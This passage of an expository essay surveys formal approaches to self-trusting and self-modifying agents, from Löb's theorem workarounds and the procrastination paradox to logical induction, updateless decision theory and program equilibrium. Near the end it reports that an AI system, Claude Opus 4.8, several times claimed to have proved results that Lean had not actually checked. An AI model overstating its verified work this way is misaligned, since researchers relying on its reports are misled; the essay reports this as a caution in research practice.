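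2. Set theory proves that every such tower is consistent. So it proves "if set theory is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, set theory is consistent".
3. If T₀ really were inconsistent, set theory could check the contradiction and then prove its own consistency. Only an inconsistent theory can do that.

So if set theory is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are consistent because each theory proves the next one consistent. Their extra axioms are therefore true, and the whole chain is sound.

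Trusting only that the next theory is consistent is enough to accept its proofs that something *never* happens. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves "no chain from Y ever reaches a refusal", but some chain does. PA can confirm this by checking that chain, so Tₙ₊₁ would prove both the claim and its negation. Tₙ can rule this out because it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. A bot that accepts whatever Tₙ proves good can therefore accept a bot that accepts whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves good.

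Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, extend the method to agents that maximise a total of rewards, where later rewards count for less. Because distant rewards add so little, "plan A earns at least as much as plan B" is equivalent to a claim about what never happens, namely that B never reaches a point where it has already earned more than A could earn in total, even if A did as well as possible from then on.

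Each agent must move to the next theory on a fixed list, and each theory is slightly weaker than the one before. But all of them contain PA, and Fallenstein shows that from some point on they have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength, so the losses do not add up as they do on the ladder. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay also proved that sound chains of this kind exist. As Łełyk and Walsh recount, they showed that PA cannot prove the general statement that every theory in such a chain proves the next consistent. An agent can therefore approve its successor without being able to prove in general that later approvals will keep working.

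### A number that the agent cannot look up

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also contains a method of Fallenstein's called *parametric polymorphism*, which keeps a single theory. We add a new symbol κ to T. It stands for some whole number, but no axiom says which. The resulting theory, Tκ, has an extra axiom for each formula φ:

if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

So when κ is positive, Tκ can infer a statement, with κ lowered by one, from a proof of the original statement in Tκ. This avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem because Tκ cannot prove that κ is positive. If the axioms of T are true of the ordinary natural numbers, induction on κ shows that the new axioms are true as well. When κ = 0, they require nothing. If they are all true when κ = n, then everything Tκ proves is also true when κ = n, which is what the axioms require when κ = n + 1. So the theorems of Tκ are true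 for every value of κ.

A bot is κ-good if no chain of at most κ bots that starts with it contains a refusal. The bot K takes the chocolate and accepts Y when Tκ proves that Y is κ-good. To approve its copy, K needs a proof that K is κ-good. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ > 0, every Y that K accepts is provably κ-good, so by the new axiom it is (κ − 1)-good. Adding K to the front of a chain makes it one bot longer, so K is κ-good. This holds for every κ, so we can conclude, reasoning outside Tκ, that no chain from K contains a refusal, however long the chain is.

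K also accepts its own version of D, the bot that needs only a proof that a proof exists. As long as κ is positive, the axiom can remove both provability operators.

The drawback is that nobody can say what κ means to the agent. κ isn't the number of successors left, because K's copies all use the same κ and never run out. K reasons as though its guarantee will end at some unknown time, although it never does. Fallenstein and Kumar later developed a related method, *model polymorphism*, in a working proof assistant.

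### Assertible instead of true

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) changes the condition on which the agent acts. Suppose a machine may act once it has proved A, and its assistant, which reasons in the same system, reports that A is provable. Letting the machine also act on □A, the statement that A is provable, would handle this case but not others in which it seems entitled to act. For example, it might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half. Or A might be a claim about all numbers, and the machine might know only that each separate case is provable.

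Weaver adds a predicate, Assert, meaning roughly that a sentence has a perfect justification. The main axiom is φ → Assert(φ). The converse, Assert(φ) → φ, is not an axiom, because adopting it would mean accepting all justifications at once, including those that rely on it. Assert also commutes with "and", "or" and "for all", so if each case of a claim is assertible, the general claim is too. Another axiom states that the other axioms are assertible. The logic does not assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false, which keeps "this sentence is not assertible" from producing a contradiction.

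The system can prove, by going through a proof line by line, that everything it proves is assertible. This is a weak form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem forbids. Write Assert(A) for "A is assertible". Weaver also shows that if the underlying axioms of arithmetic are sound, the system never proves Assert(A), Assert(Assert(A)), or any further finite nesting when A is a false sentence of arithmetic. He then lets the machine act on Assert(A) whenever it could act on A. This settles awkward cases such as "A or □A", which implies "Assert(A) or Assert(A)" and therefore Assert(A).

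Delegation is harder because each handover adds a layer. If the child acts when it proves Assert(G), the parent can conclude only Assert(Assert(G)). So Weaver gives agent i a condition with κᵢ layers and adds the axioms κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. The parent's condition then always has one more layer than the child's, as required. The new axioms do not create a contradiction, even though no ordinary whole numbers could decrease forever, because any single proof mentions only finitely many of the κᵢ. Weaver admits that the construction is nonstandard and doubts that a standard solution exists for the problem as posed. He assumes, but does not prove, that his theorems carry over to the extended system. He also offers a simpler alternative in which the second agent can prove theorems but not act.

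### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust between agents can be as bad as too little. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that waiting is still fine. Since the button will get pressed either way, it waits. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

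In a system that assumes its own proofs are sound, this reasoning is a formal proof. It fails in ordinary set theory because the agent cannot infer that a statement is true from the fact that its successor will have a proof of it. The agent therefore cannot justify waiting, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle prevents such an agent from procrastinating, and that any solution to the obstacle must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

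The lack of trust also affects Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which must prove that switching to new code is strictly better than continuing. If it continues, it will keep accepting proofs from its own axioms, which it cannot prove consistent. An inconsistent machine could accept any proposal, including the best one. The current machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that switching is better.

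The paradox rules out Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain of fully trusting theories for goals like the button. Suppose agent n waits exactly when Tₙ proves that some later agent will press. Tₙ proves that agent n + 1 either presses or has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will. Tₙ also proves that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, so it proves that some agent after n presses. The same argument works for every n, so every agent waits. No agent ever presses, and T₀ has proved a falsehood.

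This argument needs trust in only one type of sentence, which logicians call Σ₂. An agent presses when *no* text is a proof of a certain claim, so "some later agent presses" has the Σ₂ form "there is an m such that, for all texts, ...". Suppose a program could list an endless sequence of theories, each of them right about every Σ₂ sentence it proves and each proving that the next one is too. The agents would all wait, yet T₀ would correctly prove that one of them presses. This is a contradiction, so no program can list such a sequence. Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved this limit in general, and it appears in both Łełyk and Walsh and *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021). The latter adds that for a much stronger kind of soundness no such sequence exists, even one that no program could list.

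Fallenstein's sound chain therefore cannot be extended to full trust, but it can go a little further than "never" claims. Łełyk and Walsh cite a chain in which each theory proves that any Σ₁ sentence provable in the next is true. Σ₁ sentences have the form "some number passes this mechanical check." This chain is enough for agents that search for proofs for a limited time and press if they find none. Running such an agent shows whether it presses, so "some later agent presses" is a Σ₁ sentence. The theories in this chain prove only true Σ₁ sentences, so an agent waits only if a later one will press.

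Parametric polymorphism is safe for a similar reason. All theorems of Tκ are true, so an agent that waits only when it has a proof in Tκ that another agent will press the button is never wrong to wait.

The other methods work for the chocolate because a refusal would happen at a definite point in a chain, whereas failing to press the button does not happen at any particular point. Payor's definition can be adapted so that a bot is good* if it presses the button or hands over to a bot that is provably good*. For a bot that only hands over to its own copy, good*(X) is equivalent to □good*(X), so T proves good*(X) by Löb's theorem. All the copies are then certified, though none of them presses the button. cousin_it's rule would also accept a bot that never presses the button, because such a bot has not yet lost after any number of steps. Under Weaver's scheme, each agent may activate the next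 as long as the next will act in some way. Activating another agent counts as acting, so the chain of activations could continue forever without any agent pressing the button.

A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, and a *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "somebody presses the button by step 1,000" fails if nobody has pressed it by the end of that step, so the agent at step 1,000 can't rely on a successor to press it.

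*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that a method based on probabilities can fail in the same way. In the discussion under it, one commenter described the paradox as a recursion with no base case. In a finite universe, or with a countdown built into the first agent, the button does get pressed. Another commenter found it hard to care about a problem that arises only with infinitely many agents. Someone replied that any person sees at once that the button must be pressed now, so a method that misses this has not captured how people reason. Making late presses worth less would also help, but one participant asked whether we would really think it almost as good for a civilisation to last a finite time as to last forever.

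The sceptics seem largely right about keeping an agent within limits, because most limits are safety properties and deadlines are easy to add. The paradox is more useful as a test of axioms. A theory that proves a false sentence about a button could also prove false sentences about matters where no deadline would expose the error.

| Method | What the agent can approve | Extra assumption | Known defect |
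|---|---|---|---|
| Quining | Exact copies | None | Refuses a copy with one variable renamed |
| Payor's good* | Copies, and all provably good bots | T is sound | Refuses stronger axioms and indirect proofs; procrastinates |
| cousin_it's step-counting | Copies, and all provably good bots | PA is sound | Refuses stronger axioms; no use for liveness goals |
| Fully trusting chain | An agent with the next theory | Set theory is consistent | Proves falsehoods; procrastinates |
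| Fallenstein's sound chain | An agent with the next theory | Set theory is consistent | Covers only "never" claims; theories weaken slightly |
| Parametric polymorphism | Copies, and some bots that rely on indirect proofs | T is true of the ordinary numbers | κ has no clear meaning for the agent |
| Weaver's assertibility | An agent with one layer fewer | His theorems extend to the κᵢ | Allows endless delegation |

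## Does reasoning with probabilities restore self-trust?

Every agent in that table acts only on what it can prove, and each method achieves trust by imposing some restriction. People rely on one another without proof. A patient who learns that a good doctor is 95% sure of a diagnosis will usually become about 95% sure of it too. If agent A could treat its successor B in this way, it would only have to expect that about 95% of the claims B holds with 95% confidence are true, instead of having to prove that everything B proves is true.

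### Where Löb's proof breaks down

Löb's proof uses derivability conditions that degrees of belief do not obey. Under condition 2, ψ is provable if both φ and "if φ then ψ" are provable. Suppose an agent believes a statement when it gives that statement a probability of at least 0.9. The agent may give 0.9 to both φ and "if φ then ψ" but only 0.8 to ψ, so it can believe both premises without believing the conclusion.

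The counterpart of condition 3 is that an agent that believes φ is certain that it believes φ. This would follow if the agent always knew its own probabilities exactly, but no coherent agent can have such knowledge. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." An agent that knows its probability for the sentence is under 30% should be certain that the sentence is true and assign it 100%. If the agent knows its probability is 30% or more, it should be certain that the sentence is false and assign it 0.

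Let H be the sentence "H is provable in T". T proves that H and □H are equivalent, so it proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H. The probabilistic version is a sentence K that means "the agent's probability for K is at least 90%". The agent can give K a probability of 0, notice that this is below 90%, and conclude that K is false. It accepts "if I am at least 90% sure of K, then K is true" but doesn't have to believe K.

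Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors. To trust them, the agent needs a way to reason about its own probabilities without contradiction.

### Self-knowledge that is almost exact

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. In a draft paper that appeared in March 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a formal system can still contain a symbol for its own probabilities that is very nearly right. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes this result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem.

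Their *reflection principle* holds for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The part in quotation marks is a sentence in the agent's own language. Suppose the agent gives φ a probability of exactly 0.7. Then it is certain that φ's probability lies between 0.69999 and 0.70001, and equally certain of any narrower range around 0.7. But it may be unsure whether the probability is exactly 0.7.

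This small gap removes the paradox. The agent gives Yudkowsky's sentence a probability of 30%. It is certain that this probability is extremely close to 30%, but it thinks there is a 30% chance that it is slightly lower.

Christiano and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to show that such a P exists. For any candidate P, they considered all the coherent probability assignments that would describe P correctly according to the principle. The theorem guarantees that some P is among the assignments that describe it, so this P describes itself correctly. The limitation is minor. A coauthor of the report remarked in the discussion that programmers never rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers anyway.

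The proof shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to compute it. Yudkowsky therefore wrote that the Löbian obstacle was still unresolved. He wanted a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

The principle also puts too little constraint on what the agent believes about actions it is sure it will not take. A commenter constructed a case that resembles the agent with the two bills. Let G be the sentence "my probability is below 10%", so that a reflective agent gives G a probability of 10%. Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. Option B always pays $5. Since G is 90% likely to be false, A should be worth $9. But suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B. A then has probability zero, so the principle allows the agent to believe that G would probably be true if it chose A. The agent then chooses B, and its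 beliefs remain consistent.

Part of the original obstacle also remains. The reflection principle is a fact about P that people state from outside P. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that such a P must assign probability zero to the claim that it is coherent *and* obeys a reflection principle stated in its own language. P can still be certain that it is coherent. The naive proof-gated bot was in a similar position, because people outside T could see that the bot was good, but the bot could not.

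### A market in mathematical claims

A computable theory came three years later, from work on a different kind of uncertainty. An agent that has read its successor's source code knows exactly which program it is dealing with, but is unsure what the program will do because it has not had time to work that out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) call this *logical uncertainty* in *Logical Induction*. Their example is the 87,653rd digit of π, which is already determined but unknown to most people.

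Standard probability theory does not allow doubt about theorems of arithmetic. It requires P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B. The statement 1 + 1 = 2 implies every theorem of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of every theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues instead treat probabilities as prices in a market:

1. Each sentence φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n is the price of that share on day n.
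2. A slow *deductive process*, such as a program that lists the theorems of PA, publishes more results each day.
3. Traders are programs. Each day a trader looks at the prices so far and decides how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.
4. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, judged by every assignment of truth values that the published results have not yet ruled out.

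A market is a *logical inductor* if it is not exploited by any trader whose running time grows at most polynomially with the day number. This condition is called the *logical induction criterion*.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From that day on, the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. The market therefore fails the criterion, which it could meet only if the price rose towards $1.

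Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm goes through a list of all the traders, gives each one a limited budget, and combines them into one large trader, with the most weight on those early in the list. Each day it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because of the continuity rule, under which a trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must do neither at some price in between.

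The same rule handles self-reference, as in a series of sentences, one for each day, that read "my price today is below 80 cents". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, traders would buy, and if it were clearly above, they would sell. The price settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on.

A logical inductor can also come to trust a formal system through experience. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns to PA having no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. It can come to trust stronger consistent theories in the same way, including standard set theory, whereas an agent in the hierarchy T, T+1, T+2 could trust only theories weaker than its own. However, the inductor never becomes certain that PA is consistent for proofs of *every* length, and its probability for that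 claim stays strictly between 0 and 1.

### What a logical inductor believes about its future beliefs

In the simplest result about self-trust, an inductor's current estimate of a quantity is about equal to its current estimate of what it will estimate later. If the prices of some efficiently describable series of shares kept rising predictably, a trader could buy early and sell late for unlimited profit. An inductor therefore learns not to hold beliefs that it expects to revise upwards.

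The full *self-trust theorem* concerns what the inductor would believe if it knew its later opinion. In simplified form, for a later day m and a probability p,

Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p.

The inductor already gives φ a probability of about p or more, conditional on the supposition that it will give φ a probability above p on day m. (The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly, as the reflection principle does.) When p is close to 1, this is the probabilistic counterpart of □φ → φ, the step that a proof-based agent cannot take because of Löb's theorem. The inductor can take this step without knowing which sentences it will come to believe, so it satisfies the Vingean principle.

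The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n goes to infinity, but the theorem gives no useful bound on how fast. If every price on the first million days were replaced with nonsense, the result would still be a logical inductor, because changes on finitely many days do not affect the criterion. So if an agent has to decide on day 1,000 whether to install a successor, the theorem does not guarantee that the agent's opinion of that successor is reasonable by then.

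The criterion also allows any finite number of mistakes. A trader that makes $1,000 from one absurd price and nothing afterwards does not count as exploiting the market. This standard is sensible for a reasoner that makes endless predictions and can learn from each error, but poor for an agent that could lose a safety property in a single bad rewrite.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, because it wastes computing resources and has poor convergence bounds. It also only forms beliefs and does not choose actions based on them.

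### Why some agents would want to rewrite themselves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of decisions. An agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if the first does not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. An agent tiles in this sense if it never prefers to rewrite its later self. In the earlier problem, a parent had to prove that a child was safe, whereas here the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, and the question is whether a rewrite could ever have higher expected utility than leaving the later self unchanged.

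An agent that follows an ordinary decision theory can want to change how it makes decisions. In one thought experiment, a being called Omega predicts people perfectly and tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, the expected value of being someone who pays is ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only costs you $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

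Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have chosen to commit to before it observed anything, so it pays the $10 without having to rewrite itself. UDT has two versions. Let u be the agent's utility, and let E be an expected value under the agent's *prior*, its beliefs before any observation.

- **UDT 1.0** considers one observation at a time. On observing o, it takes the action a that maximises E(u | I do a when I observe o).
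- **UDT 1.1** considers whole policies, which specify an action for every possible observation. It adopts the policy π that maximises E(u | my policy is π).

The difference matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to press again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

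UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and chooses green both times. UDT 1.0 chooses separately in each round. Let p be the probability it assigns to the other instance pressing green, and assume that its own choice does not affect p. Then green is worth 10p dollars and red is worth 5(1 − p), so green is better only if p > 1/3. If the agent's prior gives the other instance a 20% chance of pressing green, green is worth $2 and red $4. Both instances therefore press red, and the agent ends up with $5 instead of $10.

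That agent would gain from changing its own code. If it could press green in the first round and also commit itself to pressing green in the second, it would be sure of $10. A theorem that a UDT 1.0 agent never prefers to modify itself therefore has to exclude such cases.

### Three theorems about staying the same

Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, given one assumption, *Policy Fairness*, that the utility of a policy depends only on its outward behaviour. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because an environment could punish every agent that leaves its code alone. Suppose one robot rewires itself with a soldering iron to refuse bribes, while another pretends to use the soldering iron and then refuses bribes by choice. Under Policy Fairness, both do equally well. Every self-modifying policy has a counterpart like this, so self-modification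 is never strictly better.

The result is correct but not very informative. UDT 1.1 chooses all its future actions in one calculation, so its later self has nothing left to decide and its earlier self does not need to trust it. A real agent cannot plan for every observation in advance.

For UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues first add *Policy Coordination*, the condition that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, then each action in that policy also looks at least as good to the agent as its actual choice. The button game violates this condition. "Always green" is the better policy, but an agent that expects its other instance to press red thinks pressing green is worse. With Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. They find this unsatisfying too, since it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its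 own decisions are good.

Their last theorem gets the same conclusion for UDT 1.0 from five narrower assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification.* A rewrite fixes what the agent does after exactly one other observation, and it cannot force a further rewrite.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* A rewrite is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then acting as it would have required.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* Suppose the agent works out the best pair of actions for two observations. It expects that leaving one of them to this calculation will be at least as good as naming the best pair outright.
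- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the action that looks best after the other observation is also part of the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will lead to.

Suppose the agent has observed o and is considering a rewrite that would force it to do x if it later observes o′. The proof compares the rewrite with leaving the code alone:

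1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as pretending to make it now and doing x at o′.
2. That is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, together with x at o′.
3. That in turn is worth no more than the best possible pair of actions for o and o′.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, together with whatever the joint calculation would select at o′.
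5. By Action Coordination, the joint calculation selects the same action at o′ as UDT 1.0 would select there by itself.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knows that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 selects at o′. So the quantity in line 4 is just the value of the best ordinary action now.

The rewrite is therefore worth no more than the best action that leaves the code unchanged. In lines 4 to 6, the agent reasons about a choice it has not yet made and knows only by description, as the Vingean principle requires. In the button game, the argument fails at line 5 because red looks best in each round considered separately, but choosing green in both rounds is best overall.

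Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax too strong because it requires the agent to know how good its future choice will be without knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing exactly how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The agent also needs expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's framework could supply these consistently, but nobody can compute it.

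The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. An agent with no strict preference for a rewrite may still make one if it is indifferent. The theorem covers only rewrites that force a single later action. It does not cover replacing a planner with a faster one, which is the main reason to build a successor. Payor's bot could approve a new planner if it had the right proof.

The earlier theorems treat self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are known with certainty. Demski's sequel, *Communication & Trust*, instead allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's later reasoning, as he explains in *Understanding Trust: Project Update*. This is more realistic, because a robot can accidentally damage its own computer.

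### Tiling with limited computing power

The theorems assume an agent that has already worked out every logical consequence of its beliefs. UDT is hard to combine with logical induction, which does not need this assumption. UDT relies on the agent's prior, and a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything, so an agent that committed to whatever seemed best on day 1 would be acting on nearly arbitrary beliefs. In *Coherent Care*, Demski acknowledges that UDT's need for a prior is a real drawback, since a decision problem does not specify one. Theories that use only the agent's current beliefs avoid this drawback.

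Such an agent learns by thinking as well as by observing, so its policy has to specify what it will do in each state of belief it might reach. To weigh these possibilities, it needs a probability for each complete list of its own prices. This is also a problem, because a sentence that states all of today's prices is much longer than any sentence the market prices today. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that assigns probabilities to these long sentences so that each day's change of prices counts as an ordinary Bayesian update. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions of this kind would allow more realistic, though still very unrealistic, tiling results.

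*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated draft that cites a manuscript of September 2025, attempts to close the gap. It first lets Faith in Joint Argmax fail by up to ε. The six-line argument uses this assumption only once, in line 4, so no rewrite looks better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. Errors in the two later steps add to this bound in the same way.

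The draft then turns to agents that face the same decision repeatedly and learn from the rewards. If their estimates track the true values, their *average* preference for self-modification tends to zero, though the preference in individual rounds may not. For example, an agent that makes a serious error in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on never stops making errors, but it makes only 20 in the first million rounds, and its average error tends to zero.

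The result also needs further conditions. One option is that the agent's action after one observation carries no information about its action after the other, and that one action is best whatever happens after the other observation. Another is that the agent tries every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often. According to the draft, this never requires an actual rewrite, because pretending to make one provides the same information. But the agent will still try ordinary actions that do irreversible harm. No journal or conference appears to have published the draft, so its theorems have had much less scrutiny than the short proofs they build on.

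### How small errors can grow

Whether an error of at most ε per decision is harmless depends on how an agent values the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues had studied this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), where they compared three ways an agent that can change its own goals might judge a rewrite.

A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have then. A chess program of this type would replace "win the game" with "every outcome scores 1", because the new goal would be fully met however the game ended. An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current goal but ignores how a rewrite will change its later choices, so it may make a bad rewrite by accident. A *realistic* agent also uses its current goal, but it predicts how its rewritten self would behave and rewrites itself only if the new version would do at least as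 well by that goal. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for realistic agents. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is of this type.

Their theorem assumes perfect rationality. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak drop this assumption in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020). They show that an agent's performance can deteriorate exponentially even if it always chooses an option within ε of the best.

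For example, suppose an agent can earn up to 1 point at each step and values each point 10% less for every step it has to wait. A perfect agent's future is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 points. Let the permitted error ε be 0.01, a thousandth of that total. If the agent rewrites itself to earn nothing from step 66 onwards, it loses 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096 points, in today's value. This is less than ε, so the rewrite is allowed.

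An agent that could not modify itself would have to choose again at step 66, when the future would again be worth 10 points and the agent could not give up more than 0.01 of them. Self-modification removes this later choice. A loss that seems to be 0.01 today is 0.01/0.9ᵗ at step t, which grows exponentially until it reaches the full 10 points.

Tětek and colleagues found that the harm does not grow over time if an agent instead has slightly wrong values, a slightly inaccurate model of the world or the wrong discount rate. The main concern is therefore the failure to choose the best action, which every agent with limited computing power has to some degree. An agent that gives distant rewards very little weight is particularly vulnerable to the resulting harm.

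A realistic agent may also judge rewrites by an imperfect measure of its goal. Moser and colleagues observe that no agent had changed its goals in their example of drift, where the bounded score rose while the true score fell.

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) identifies when agents that learn from data can keep a guarantee from learning theory after modifying themselves. The guarantee, which is often available for ordinary predictors, is that one that does well on a large enough sample will probably do well on new cases from the same source, whatever the source is. It survives self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the *capacity* of the predictors the agent could turn itself into, where capacity is roughly how complicated a pattern a predictor can fit. Without such a limit, the agent may eventually become flexible enough to fit any sample, and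 doing well on the sample is then no evidence that it will do well on new cases. The proposed safeguard accepts a rewrite only if it does better on separate validation data by a set margin and stays below a capacity cap.

This fixed test is easy to apply, but it bounds only how often the agent is wrong on cases like those it has seen, so the test can miss a rare fault.

### Why Demski gave up on the logical approach

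Demski has said he has lost interest in solving the tiling problem with Löb's theorem and its workarounds. He thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that their solutions look much less suspicious than the logical ones. He also considers expected value a better description of how agents behave. He thinks researchers should prove properties of the whole system rather than require an agent to prove a safety condition for every action. They should show that these properties tile under the most reasonable assumptions they can find, then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly false. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to be useful for cooperation between agents.

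This is persuasive for goals that involve weighing outcomes against each other, such as building a successor that does more good, but less so for strict limits. An agent that maximises expected utility will accept a small chance of exceeding a limit if the expected benefit is large enough, while a proof-gated agent will not act until it has its proof. Nobody has yet produced a probabilistic counterpart of Payor's result, in which a computable agent approves a newly written successor at a definite time and for checkable reasons.

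Demski's research has moved closer to what happens in AI companies. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page from a training programme for safety researchers, he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory. He uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI, and asks when the first should trust the second. He adapted his criterion from a philosophy paper, *Deference Done Better*. Roughly, you should defer to an expert if, for any quantity, learning that the expert's estimate is at least t would make your own estimate at least t. The self-trust theorem has the same form, with the inductor's later self as the expert.

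Demski describes this work in *What comes with cheap math?* (2026). He and Anson Berns developed many of the results in conversation with Claude Opus 4.8, which they asked to verify everything in Lean. Several times, Demski found large gaps between what the AI said it had proved and what Lean had checked. He adds that even a correct Lean proof cannot show whether a mathematical model fits the world, and that it is easy to make an argument work by adding assumptions. Demski's model leaves out self-fulfilling predictions, such as the one that led the agent with the two bills to take the five.

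## What can programs prove about each other by reading source code?

An agent struggles to approve a successor because it cannot prove □φ → φ for the claims that matter. But when two programs read each other's source code before acting, their programmers can write them so that □φ → φ is provable for the statement φ = "both programs cooperate". Löb's theorem then gives φ, which is why Demski expects reasoning like Löb's to remain useful for cooperation.

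### A dilemma between readable programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second plays C | Second plays D |
|---|---|---|
| First plays C | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First plays D | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players therefore defect, they get 0 each, although they would have gotten 2 each by both cooperating.

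Now suppose each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by replacing their own program while the other stays the same. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, but there is also a cooperative one:

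```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's source = my source: return C
    else: return D
```

Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and earn 2 each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who switches earns at most 0. Neither player therefore has a reason to switch.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, objects that this kind of cooperation is very fragile. Both programs defect if one programmer adds a comment to the code or translates it from C++ into Python. The chocolate bot that accepted only exact copies of itself had the same weakness.

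### Cooperation by proof

Bárász, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a proof about behaviour in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their simplest program is usually called FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with me": return C
    else: return D
```

If PA is sound, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when the opponent really does cooperate with it.

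The outcome is less clear when two FairBots play each other. Each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate, which depends on a proof about the first, and so on without end. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a version with a limited proof search. Most expected both programs to defect, and none at first gave the right answer for a valid reason.

In fact they cooperate. Let A and B be two programs that follow FairBot's rule, perhaps with quite different code. Write a for "A cooperates with B" and b for "B cooperates with A", and let φ be "a and b". PA can prove each of these lines:

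1. □φ → □a, and □φ → □b. A proof that both cooperate yields a proof about each.
2. □b → a, and □a → b. This is what the two programs' code does.
3. □φ → φ, from lines 1 and 2.
4. φ, by Löb's theorem.

PA can prove that A and B cooperate without proving its own soundness, because both programs are written to cooperate when they find such a proof. A parent that wants to approve its successor needs the further principle "if this action is provably safe, then it is safe", since proving an action safe does not cause it to be safe. The cooperation argument also does not depend on how the programs implement their rule. According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, two such programs can cooperate even if they use different formal systems.

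### Putting a limit on the search

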